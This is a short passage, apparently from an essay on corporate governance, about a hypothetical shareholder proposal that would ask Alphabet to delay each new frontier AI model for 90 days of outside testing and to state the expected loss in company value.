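To show how much value shareholders would give up for safety, a proposal would have to state the expected loss. For example, it could ask Alphabet to hold back every new frontier model for 90 days of outside testing and state that this might lower the company's value by 2 percent. Alphabet would probably try to exclude it from the ballot as ordinary business. If the proposal reached a vote, its supporters could no longer tell fund managers that it was good for returns.
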